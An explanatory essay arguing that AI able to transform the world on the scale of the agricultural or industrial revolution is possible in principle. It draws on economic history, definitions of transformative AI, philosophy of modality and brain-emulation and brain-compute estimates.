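# Whether AI could transform the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution: the case that it is possible in principle

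## The agricultural and industrial revolutions and the meaning of "transformative AI"

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about when it might arrive, and many people doubt that they would welcome it. The question of whether anything rules it out is more basic than either dispute.

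The best-known recent statement of this possibility is an 88-word open letter, "We Must Act Now". Four economists organised it and released it on 13 July 2026: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who was on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could drive "an unprecedented transformation of our economy, larger than the Industrial Revolution", in far less time. They also mentioned job losses and gains in living standards, and asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it complements people. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed by the day of release, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital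 Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the number was near 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

The signers include Paul Krugman on the political left and Tyler Cowen on the right. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, though a reader can fairly discount their names because their employers sell AI. Daron Acemoglu of MIT is a more informative signer, because his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* had calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over a decade. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports the matching estimate for GDP as a gain of 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years, which is how much the US economy usually grows in four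 to six months.

Acemoglu's reasons for signing were fairly narrow. In an interview for Guggenheim's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026), a Washington Post newsletter, he said he was surprised by how fast AI had improved in late 2025 and early 2026, especially AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. But he expected that AI could do about 10% of jobs within ten years, which would be very disruptive but still far short of another Industrial Revolution. His signature therefore endorses only the claim that a change on that scale could happen. Axios attributed the breadth of the agreement to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague".

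Most of the published criticism was about the policy sentence. The economist David Henderson accepted the first two points but objected to the word "steer". Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, declined to sign because the letter named no policy. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution ridiculed the call to action but granted that "AI might have big effects". None of the three said that the transformation could not happen. Still, the number of signatures is poor evidence about what is possible, and the letter, at 88 words, is too short to include an argument.

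An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them, instead of on rules that a programmer wrote out. During training, a computer sets these numbers by running the model on many examples or practice problems, measuring how far its answers fall short, and adjusting the numbers in the direction that would have done better. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures what a model can do on those tasks, but the letter's comparison is about what happens to an economy, so its yardstick has to come from history.

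### What the two revolutions changed

People began to farm around 10,000 BCE. Before that, everyone lived by hunting and gathering, and the world had perhaps several million people. By the first century CE it had a few hundred million, most of them farmers and many of them living in states with cities, armies and taxes. Population growth over those ten thousand years averaged only about 0.04% a year. Farming did not make the typical person much richer either, because the extra food mostly fed extra people. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, the grant-maker whose definition of transformative AI is now the usual one, guesses that quality of life fell noticeably with the rise of agriculture, and that more people came to live under steep hierarchies and even slavery. Agriculture counts as a revolution because it greatly increased the population and changed how people lived together.

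The Industrial Revolution, which historians usually place in Britain between about 1760 and 1830, did raise incomes. Muehlhauser gathered the long-run figures in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* World output per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for the cost of living, stayed between 90 and 200 from ancient times to 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Life expectancy had stayed between roughly 25 and 30 years for as far back as anyone can estimate, then rose by about 36 years. Almost everyone had lived in extreme poverty, but by 2000 most people did not. Population grew from about one billion in 1800 to six billion in 2000, so total output grew around two-hundredfold. British industry drew 85,000 horsepower from steam, water and wind in 1760 and 9.8 million in 1907, according to figures that Crafts (2003) reproduces in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*.

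The ancient incomes are reconstructions and could be far off, but the gap is so large that it would remain after any plausible correction. Muehlhauser raises a more serious caution, that crediting all of this to the Industrial Revolution is a convenient assumption, "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". The gains also came late for many workers. An economic historian writing for LSE (2022) points out that rising material living standards in early industrial England did not necessarily bring better health or shorter hours. A transformation on this scale can be bad for many people for a long time, and calling AI "transformative" does not imply that its effects would be good.

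Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 0.1% a year, roughly the rate in the pre-industrial world, doubling takes about 690 years, so a person could fail to notice any growth in a lifetime. At 3%, the average for the United States since 1947, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, a rate economists often use to mark "explosive" growth, it doubles in 2.6 years and rises almost fourteenfold in a decade.

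British growth during the Industrial Revolution was slow compared with that of a fast-growing country today. Crafts puts it at 0.6% a year for 1760–80, 1.7% for 1780–1831 and 2.4% for 1831–73, so the doubling time fell from about 116 years to 41 and then to 29. Unlike earlier growth, it kept going. Nobel Prize Outreach (2025), in its background to that year's economics prize, describes the same pattern across the industrialised countries, where sustained growth of almost 2% a year doubles incomes over a working life.

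### Why it happened

The case for transformative AI rests partly on a reading of this history. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) says that the two revolutions appear to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people developed through "applied human intelligence". If human intelligence drove those revolutions, a cheap artificial supply of intelligence might bring about comparable changes. Historians agree less about the causes of the revolutions than this argument suggests.

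Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 prize, comes closest to it. Mokyr's explanation depends on two kinds of useful knowledge: the regularities in nature that explain why something works, and the instructions or recipes for doing it. Craftsmen had always had recipes, but according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025), innovations could follow one another in a self-generating process only once people also had scientific explanations for them. Mokyr adds that a society must also be open to new ideas and willing to let them change things.

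*What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?* summarises Robert Allen's argument that firms adopted the great inventions when and where it was profitable, and that high wages and the price of energy determined where that was. A machine that saves labour by burning coal is a good investment only if labour is expensive and coal is cheap. The adoption of high-pressure steam engines, which burn much less coal, fits this account. Engineers pioneered them in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, while textile mills with cheap coal ignored them for decades.

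Evidence from within England conflicts with Allen's explanation on both wages and coal. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s and found that industry grew in places that began with low wages and strong mechanical skills. Banks, literacy and closeness to coal explained little. This is a serious problem for a simple version of Allen's explanation but doesn't refute it, because a comparison among English counties cannot detect an advantage that all of England had over France or China. Mokyr (2021) attributes the mechanical skills to an institution, British apprenticeship.

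Every one of these explanations includes inventive people, but none of the historians thinks that invention was enough. Human brains were also much the same for tens of thousands of years before anyone planted a field, so raw intelligence cannot explain why farming began when it did, or why factories began in Britain and not in Rome. Climate, population, accumulated knowledge, prices and institutions must account for the timing. This leaves a weaker premise, that applied intelligence was necessary for both revolutions but other conditions determined when and where it had its effect. That is enough to support a claim about possibility. Much of the world already has markets, laboratories, engineers and abundant energy, and AI would add a great deal more applied intelligence. This does not guarantee a transformation, since an economy may lack something else it needs.

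### How little steam added at first

Steam power, which most people associate with the Industrial Revolution, contributed little to measured growth for about sixty years after James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769. Crafts found this using growth accounting, which splits output growth into contributions from capital, labour and total factor productivity. The contributions of capital and labour are their growth rates weighted by their shares of national income, and growth in total factor productivity is whatever remains. In Britain between 1780 and 1831, output grew by 1.7% a year, of which capital accounted for 0.6 percentage points, labour for 0.8 and total factor productivity for 0.3.

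Crafts applied the same logic to steam engines alone. From 1870 to 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and income from steam engines was about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Better engines also cut the yearly cost of one horsepower from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Across 9.7 million horsepower, that saved about £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP, which adds another 0.05 points a year when spread over forty years. Horsepower per worker had grown just as fast from 1800 to 1830, but income from engines was only 0.4% of national income, so the same multiplication gives almost nothing. Crafts added the railways in the same way.

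| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Steam's contribution to the growth of British output per worker, in percentage points a year, from Crafts.*

The delay arose because early engines were inefficient and water wheels were cheap. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services barely used any. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

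Crafts measured only steam's direct contribution, and says the method cannot show how much slower growth would have been without steam. The figures also leave out indirect gains, such as those from factories moving to cities once they no longer needed a river, though Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850. Even with these limits, the record shows that a technology can be revolutionary without moving the productivity figures in its first decade or two, so the lack of an early effect from AI would not rule out a revolutionary one later. But steam's history is weak evidence that AI will be revolutionary, because most technologies with disappointing early results never become so.

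### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky wrote the 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether AI belonged among its priorities, and gave two definitions in it. The rough one covers any AI that sets off a change on the scale of the two great revolutions, or a bigger one. Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which a system can meet by any of three routes:

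- AI could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people later come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- A technology that is itself built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of such a transition.

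Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other. The jobs definition concerns what a system can do and at what price, so a system could meet it without causing a transition if laws or habits kept it out of most workplaces. The definition also specifies jobs as they were in 2016. Without a fixed date, the set of jobs would keep changing, because people invent new jobs as machines take over old ones. Machines have taken over most of the farm work that occupied most of humanity in 1800, and few people would call that a small change just because the farmers' descendants found other work.

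Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most people took the term to mean something smaller, like the "4th industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution is much larger than that of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, either world war, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. He adds in a footnote that the eventual effect of industrialisation may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had yet to happen. In 1810, by Crafts' figures, steam was adding about 0.02 percentage points a year. If AI follows a similar course, the decisive developments could come well before anyone can measure their effects, which makes the definition hard to apply to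 one's own time.

Some people now expect AI to have a larger impact than the Industrial Revolution. Guggenheim reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects the impact to be perhaps ten times as large, though nobody has specified the unit of measurement.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to clarify looser uses of the term by defining three levels. All three require change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI, the middle level, changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI also changes the long-run path of measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Confusingly, Karnofsky's "transformative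 AI" matches the radical level, not the middle one that shares its name. The claim at issue here is also about the radical level, so an argument that AI will be "the new electricity" is not enough to support it.

The term also differs from two others that people often treat as synonyms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Karnofsky imagines an AI that speeds up research enormously by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, but is useless at most other jobs. It would be transformative without being AGI. An AGI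 could also fail to be transformative if it cost more to run than the people it might replace. The definition does not require consciousness or feelings, so an argument that machines can never have them does not count against the possibility of transformative AI unless it also shows that machines without them could not do the work.

### Electricity, the internet and today's AI

Electricity is the hardest test of the definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that trying to do without it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, but they place it one level below the Industrial Revolution because it did not by itself change the trend in human well-being in the same way. This ranking depends a good deal on how they attribute growth. In the figures above, output per person rose a little over threefold in the nineteenth century and almost tenfold in the twentieth, when electricity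 and the internal combustion engine spread. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count all of that growth as the continuing result of one break in the trend, which they do not credit to any single machine. They say they do not know why steam led to change on a different scale from electricity. On their reading, AI would have to change the trend again to be radically transformative, and keeping the modern growth rate going for another century would not be enough.

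That is a high bar for one technology, but they give a reason why AI might meet it. History's radical changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, and AI is arguably a method that produces a cluster, including language, vision and robotics. This reason is not decisive, because electricity also led to lighting, motors and telephones, yet it is still on the middle level. A stronger reason is that AI might itself invent new technologies, which neither electricity nor steam could do.

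Computers and the internet more clearly fall short of this standard. According to the figures Crafts used for comparison, information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per worker between 1974 and 1990, and about 1.8 points between 1996 and 2001. Steam never added more than 0.38 points a year. Yet the long-run US growth rate stayed at about 3% a year. A technology can add a lot to growth each year without raising the overall rate if it replaces an older source of growth that is running out.

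The AI of 2026 has not brought about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, so by the rough definition it is not transformative. Smith noted in July that American employment rates for people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, although The Next Web cites payroll data in which jobs for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations were shrinking by more than 4% a year. It is easier to argue that AI is transformative at the narrow level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the surveillance and autonomous weapons already within reach when they wrote could irreversibly change policing or war, even without further technical advances. By Muehlhauser's reasoning about 1810, we could not tell from current economic statistics whether AI has already begun a larger change.

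## What "possible in principle" means, and the argument in four premises

Whether AI could ever cause such a change depends on what "could" means, and is a separate question from whether it has already begun to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) illustrates different senses of "cannot" with examples. Nothing can travel faster than light, one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, and a prisoner cannot leave a palace with locked doors. A key would open the palace and a faster aircraft would shorten the journey, but no invention would let anything travel faster than light. Objections to transformative AI vary in the same way, and showing that AI is expensive or unreliable does not show that transformative AI is impossible.

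### Five senses of "possible"

*The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, 2007) defines the two most basic senses of "possible". A thing is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. A married bachelor is not even logically possible. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible, because its description contains no contradiction, but physically impossible.

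Some tasks break no law of nature but would take far too many steps to compute. Computer scientists call a task tractable if the number of steps grows only moderately, as a polynomial, with the size of the problem. Computing the permanent of a square grid of numbers is not tractable by any known method. The permanent is found by choosing one number from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplying them together, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum except that half the products are subtracted. That difference allows a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of a 100-by-100 grid in about a million steps. The best known exact method for the permanent takes about *n* × 2ⁿ steps for *n* rows. For the same grid that is about 10³² steps, which would take four million years on a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. Each extra row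 roughly doubles the work, so a machine twice as fast could handle only about one more row in the same time. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (Orzel, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proved one fundamental difference between the permanent and the determinant.

A tractable task can still need more resources than anyone can get. Simulating a brain atom by atom is tractable, because the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. But a brain has about 10²⁶ atoms, and the simulation would have to update each one about 10¹⁵ times per simulated second. Even at one step per update, the same machine would need more than 200,000 times the age of the universe to simulate one second. Any practical brain emulation would have to leave out nearly all of this detail.

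Finally, some things are possible but not worth doing. Physicists at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, turn lead into gold as a by-product of their experiments. Lead nuclei that narrowly miss each other at high energy can lose protons and become gold, according to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*. The Wigner Research Centre for Physics puts the yield for 2015–2018 at about 86 billion gold nuclei, which weighed 29 picograms in total and lasted a fraction of a second. At any recent price, that much gold is worth less than a millionth of a cent.

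Transformative AI is possible in principle if no law of logic, physics or computation rules it out. People must also be able to obtain the necessary data, chips and energy at some point, and the work must be able to become cheap enough for wide use. These further conditions are needed because Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects, and a machine that did a scientist's work for a billion dollars an hour would change very little. A high price today is a fundamental barrier only if something would keep it high forever.

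### No date and no inevitability

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues for a stronger conclusion, that AI of at least human level *will* exist. That conclusion needs two qualifications. One is "before long", which can mean within centuries. The other is "absent defeaters", which are things that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention. A claim of mere possibility needs neither qualification.

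People who accept that transformative AI is possible disagree widely about when it might arrive. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within twenty years, though he treated timing as a separate and "thornier" question. He also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought that an AI that turns evil might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. All of these views are consistent with thinking that transformative AI is possible in principle.

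Something that is possible may also never happen, or may happen for a while and then stop. Until 2003, Concorde carried passengers from London to New York in about three and a half hours. The flight now takes roughly twice as long, although the faster trip is still physically possible.

### What the claim is good for

The philosopher Jerry Fodor dismissed claims of this kind: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." He was replying in 2005 to the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *So How Does the Mind Work?* defended the view that the mind is a system of computational organs that evolved by natural selection. Fodor doubted that such a system could explain abduction, the reasoning a detective or doctor uses to look for the best explanation of the facts. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) quote the line against today's AI industry in *Reclaiming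 AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but say the industry wrongly takes this to show that engineers can build a human-like mind soon.

Fodor is right that the claim gives no instructions for building anything, but it does help people decide what to work on. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers divides the problem into flexible thinking, creative thinking and abduction, and tries to show only that "no reason of principle" prevents a solution. Carruthers admits that a solution would require a worked-out computational model of the whole mind. If the argument succeeds, it is at least reasonable to keep looking for a solution.

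The claim also matters for planning. If transformative AI were as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, its probability would be zero however much companies spent, and nobody would need to prepare for it. If it is possible, its probability and timing are worth debating, especially since large companies are trying to build it.

### The four premises and what would refute them

The argument for the possibility of transformative AI has four premises.

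| Premise | What would refute it | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Applied human intelligence drove the agricultural and industrial revolutions. | Evidence that both would have happened much as they did without new ideas and inventions | Historical |
| 2. Human intelligence is the working of a physical system, so artificial systems could do the same work. | Something that affects what people can do and that no artificial system could reproduce or replace | Philosophical, sometimes with help from mathematics or physics |
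| 3. People can find and build such systems with obtainable data, computing power and energy. | A proof that every method of finding one needs more of these than people could ever obtain | Computational or technical |
| 4. Cheap, abundant work of that kind could change the economy and society on a revolutionary scale. | A bottleneck, meaning something production cannot do without, that would hold growth near its present rate however cheap intelligence became | Economic |

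Premises 2, 3 and 4 are enough to conclude that AI could bring about a transition comparable to either revolution. The history in premise 1 makes premise 4 believable, since the best reason to expect a lot from abundant intelligence is what a limited supply has already done. Historians also give weight to coal, wages and institutions, but premise 4 would lose much support only if premise 1 were badly wrong, not just incomplete.

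Critics of the conclusion dispute different premises. A dualist, who thinks that a non-physical mind affects the brain, denies premise 2. The physicist Roger Penrose seems to deny it as well, because he thinks no computation can match human thought. But Chalmers points out that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system that uses unusual quantum processes, and engineers might one day build a machine that uses them too. Van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that cognition is computation and attack premise 3 with a proof of intractability. Acemoglu's low estimates of AI's economic effect bear on premise 4 but cover only the next ten years.

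Refuting one premise would defeat this argument but would not prove the conclusion false. Even if human thought depended on something no machine could copy, a machine might still do the same work in another way, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

### Who has to prove what

"Nothing fundamental prevents it" is a claim about every possible barrier, including undiscovered ones, and no one can check them all. The same is true of any machine that does not exist yet, so it is unreasonable to require proof that there is no barrier. But the claim needs more support than the fact that nobody has found one.

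The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* distinguishes what is possible from what is possible for all anyone knows. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For all anyone knew when the article appeared, the conjecture could be true or false, but one of these is mathematically impossible. The article also retells Ian Hacking's story of a salvage crew looking for a wreck. The mate misreads an old log and says that the ship may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise at the time, but a careful reading of the log would have shown that the ship sank at least thirty miles further south. A person who believes in transformative AI only because no one has disproved it could be wrong in the same way.

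Perpetual motion machines face a real barrier. Inventors spent centuries trying to build machines that would do useful work forever without fuel. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining their designs in 1775, decades before physicists settled on the law that energy cannot come from nothing. That law rules out every such design, including those nobody has thought of yet, and nothing in nature breaks it.

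Heavier-than-air flight also looked hopeless to some serious scientists, even though birds are heavier than air and fly. In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb pointed out that doubling a flying machine in every dimension makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. A machine large enough to carry a person therefore seemed likely to be too heavy for its wings. The geometry is correct, but designers could also change the shape, use lighter materials or build a better engine, and the Wright brothers flew that December.

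Human brains show that intelligence is physically possible, much as birds showed that flight was. Perpetual motion has never had such an example. Philosophers generally accept that whatever exists is possible. The *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) gives the example of trees, which exist and so are possible. Peter van Inwagen, whose views it summarises, is much more cautious about remote possibilities. According to Mallozzi and colleagues, he compares them to objects too far away to see clearly, about which people should withhold judgement. Being able to imagine something is weak evidence that it is possible, since people can also imagine transparent iron. A convincing robot scientist in a film therefore does not show that such a machine is possible. Actual brains are some evidence that it is, but they do not prove that people can build one, just as birds did not prove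 that people could build aeroplanes.

A failed search for a barrier is also evidence that none exists, and a better search gives stronger evidence. Suppose someone initially thinks a barrier exists with probability *p*, and that researchers would by now have found it with probability *d* if it existed. If researchers have found none, the probability of a barrier should fall to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Starting from 50%, it falls to 17% if *d* is 0.8, but only to 44% if *d* is 0.2. For AI, however, van Rooij and colleagues say they have found a barrier, so whether the search has failed depends on whether their proof applies.

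Anyone who says that transformative AI is impossible should name the law or theorem that rules it out and show that it covers every design, while those who say it is possible should give a positive reason to believe each premise. Karnofsky does not give these reasons. He says that conversations with experts would lead "relatively straightforwardly" to the view that transformative AI is possible in principle, but he does not set out the experts' arguments. He concedes that the claim of such an extreme development faces a fairly high burden of argument, and he warns against treating "I can't prove that the probability is very low" as a reason to think the probability is high.

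### Transformation without human likeness

The argument concludes that AI could transform the world, which may not require a human-like mind. Karnofsky thought there were many paths to transformative AI, and that some would not involve copying even most of what the brain does. He imagined, for example, an AI that speeds up research but is useless at most other jobs.

An objection to artificial general intelligence (AGI) therefore doesn't by itself rule out transformative AI. Even if AGI would transform the world, it may not be the only AI that could. Nobody will ever breed a horse that runs at 200 kilometres an hour, but people travel at that speed by train. To get from "AGI is impossible" to "transformative AI is impossible", a critic must add that transformation requires the ability that machines would lack. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human generality with a person who plays chess,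 works out why an opponent has left the room angry, and later uses the episode in a novel. Even if no machine will ever have that range, a critic would still have to show that inventing a very cheap source of energy requires it.

Chalmers gives a similar reply to people who doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. He can replace general intelligence in his argument with one particular ability, such as programming, as long as systems that are better at it can build systems that are better still. He then has to link that ability to something people care about. He finds a link to doing science more plausible than a link to being happy, but doesn't treat either as obvious.

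Suppose Karnofsky's research AI cannot hold a natural conversation or use a body, and prints its plans for experiments in stiff technical notation. Being unable to converse would be a nuisance and would rule out some work, such as interviewing patients, but other scientists could still read its plans. The lack of a body is more serious, because someone has to build and test the technologies that Karnofsky says might transform the world, which include much greater control over human biology, cheap clean energy and radically better manufacturing.

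On a strict reading, then, the system fails the research route in Karnofsky's detailed definition, because it could not do everything that human scientists do without their help. It could still meet his rough definition if people or robots did the laboratory work. How much it would speed up research depends on the field. Instant thinking would make a project only twice as fast if thinking took half the time and experiments the rest, but ten times as fast if thinking took nine-tenths. The speedup could be larger if a better researcher needed fewer experiments. The argument needs weaker versions of premises 2 and 3 for a narrow system like this than for AGI, but the system leaves more of the work to people, which makes premise 4 harder to defend.

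## The arguments from the brain and from evolution

The second and third premises hold that an artificial system could do the work of human intelligence, and that people could find and build one. The best evidence for both is the human brain, an intelligent system that arose naturally from ordinary matter. Engineers might copy the brain. Since evolution produced intelligence through an undirected process, they might also find it by searching more cleverly. Copying a brain onto a computer would work only if a computer can imitate what a brain does, which is a question for the theory of computation.

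### What a computer can imitate

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or machine can follow without using judgement, such as the method for long division. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that carries out algorithms by reading and writing symbols on an endless paper tape divided into squares. At each step, the machine uses a fixed table of rules to determine what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter next, based on its current state and the symbol on the current square. Turing proved that a single machine can carry out any algorithm that the others can. If someone writes another machine's table on the tape in code, this universal machine can look up each rule and apply it. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop is a universal machine, which is why the same laptop can do accounts and play chess.

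The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure with unlimited time and paper. Nobody can prove this, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea. But mathematicians in the 1930s defined the idea in several very different ways, and all the definitions covered the same computations. The thesis applies only to what a person can compute by following a procedure, and a brain might do something else. It therefore doesn't prove that a computer can do whatever a brain does, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

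The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version in 1985 that does apply to brains. On this version, a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. It has to be a quantum computer because an ordinary one works in discrete steps and cannot exactly represent quantities that vary continuously. The usual, slightly weaker claim about ordinary computers is that they can approximate any physical system as closely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Deutsch concluded that the laws of physics imply that AGI must be possible, although he thought nobody yet knew how to write the program.

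Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about nature, so an experiment could refute it. None has so far, and physicists routinely compute what their equations predict. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject the principle because they think no mathematical model can capture a system as complex as the brain. Even if the principle is true, it sets no limit on how long a computation may take, so an atom-by-atom simulation of a brain could satisfy it and still be too slow to be useful.

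### The emulation argument

Chalmers turns the idea of copying a brain into an argument with three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

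The first premise uses "machine" broadly, for any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys appear to be machines in this sense, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is an exception. Someone who denies the premise would probably have to claim that a non-physical mind changes what neurons do. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this kind, and he suspects that engineers could emulate even a non-physical influence. He does not consider the matter entirely settled. Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that nobody can yet record all of a neuron's inputs at once, so a small unexplained influence would be hard to detect.

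Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, which is nearly Deutsch's principle, and by pointing to the steady progress of biology. The first argument is not enough, because simulating a brain at that level would take too much computing power. The premise therefore depends on whether people can discover which details matter.

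An emulation does not have to predict a particular person's next sentence. Small errors in a weather model grow until its forecasts are useless after a couple of weeks, but the model still produces realistic weather. Similarly, an emulated engineer could have different ideas from the original and still be just as good at the job.

Discovering which details matter could still be very hard. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a microprocessor used in home computers of the 1970s and 1980s. They could observe and alter any part of the simulated chip. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information. The simulation worked because its builders had copied the chip's circuits and already knew how a transistor behaves. People can therefore emulate a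 machine without understanding it as a whole, but they need a complete diagram and a good model of each part, and neuroscientists have neither for the human brain.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour and an emulation would do roughly what a person would do. This definition sets aside John Searle's doubt that a program could understand anything. That is harmless here because transformative AI is also defined by what it does. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose attack the second premise instead.

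The clause "absent defeaters" makes an exception only for cases where people have an ability but fail to use it, for example because of a worldwide ban. If emulation were beyond human engineering, the second premise would be false. Chalmers admits in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of ability. If emulating one brain took more electricity than the world generates, one could say that people lacked the ability, or that they had it but circumstances kept them from using it. For the possibility of transformative AI, it matters only whether the shortage would ever end.

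Emulation also has a limit that other methods may not have. Chalmers doubts that emulation alone would lead to anything more intelligent than people, because making a copy of a brain more accurate would not make it more intelligent than the original. Emulation could still be transformative if copies were cheap, since a company could run a million copies of one good engineer.

### How much computing power matches a brain

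In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith assumes that a powerful enough computer could do any cognitive task that a brain can, so the report is not evidence for that claim. He asks how powerful the computer would have to be, and measures power in floating-point operations per second. One operation is a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication.

His main method is to count the signals between neurons. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it triggers the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike a second on average, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each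 arrival requires one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to a running total in the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows more operations for complicated synapses, for determining whether a neuron fires and for learning, and arrives at a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith uses a much lower rate, mainly because of work that Peter Lennie published in 2003. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and that 13 a second would use more than the whole body.

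The number of operations needed for each spike is harder to estimate. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations just for the way a synapse's response rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. Estimates that count proteins reach 10²¹ operations a second for the whole brain, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimates that simulating its molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Carlsmith leaves out most of this chemistry because it can affect what a person does only by changing the signals that cells send to one another. That is a good reason to ignore processes that don't affect the signals, but it doesn't establish that predicting the signals takes little computation.

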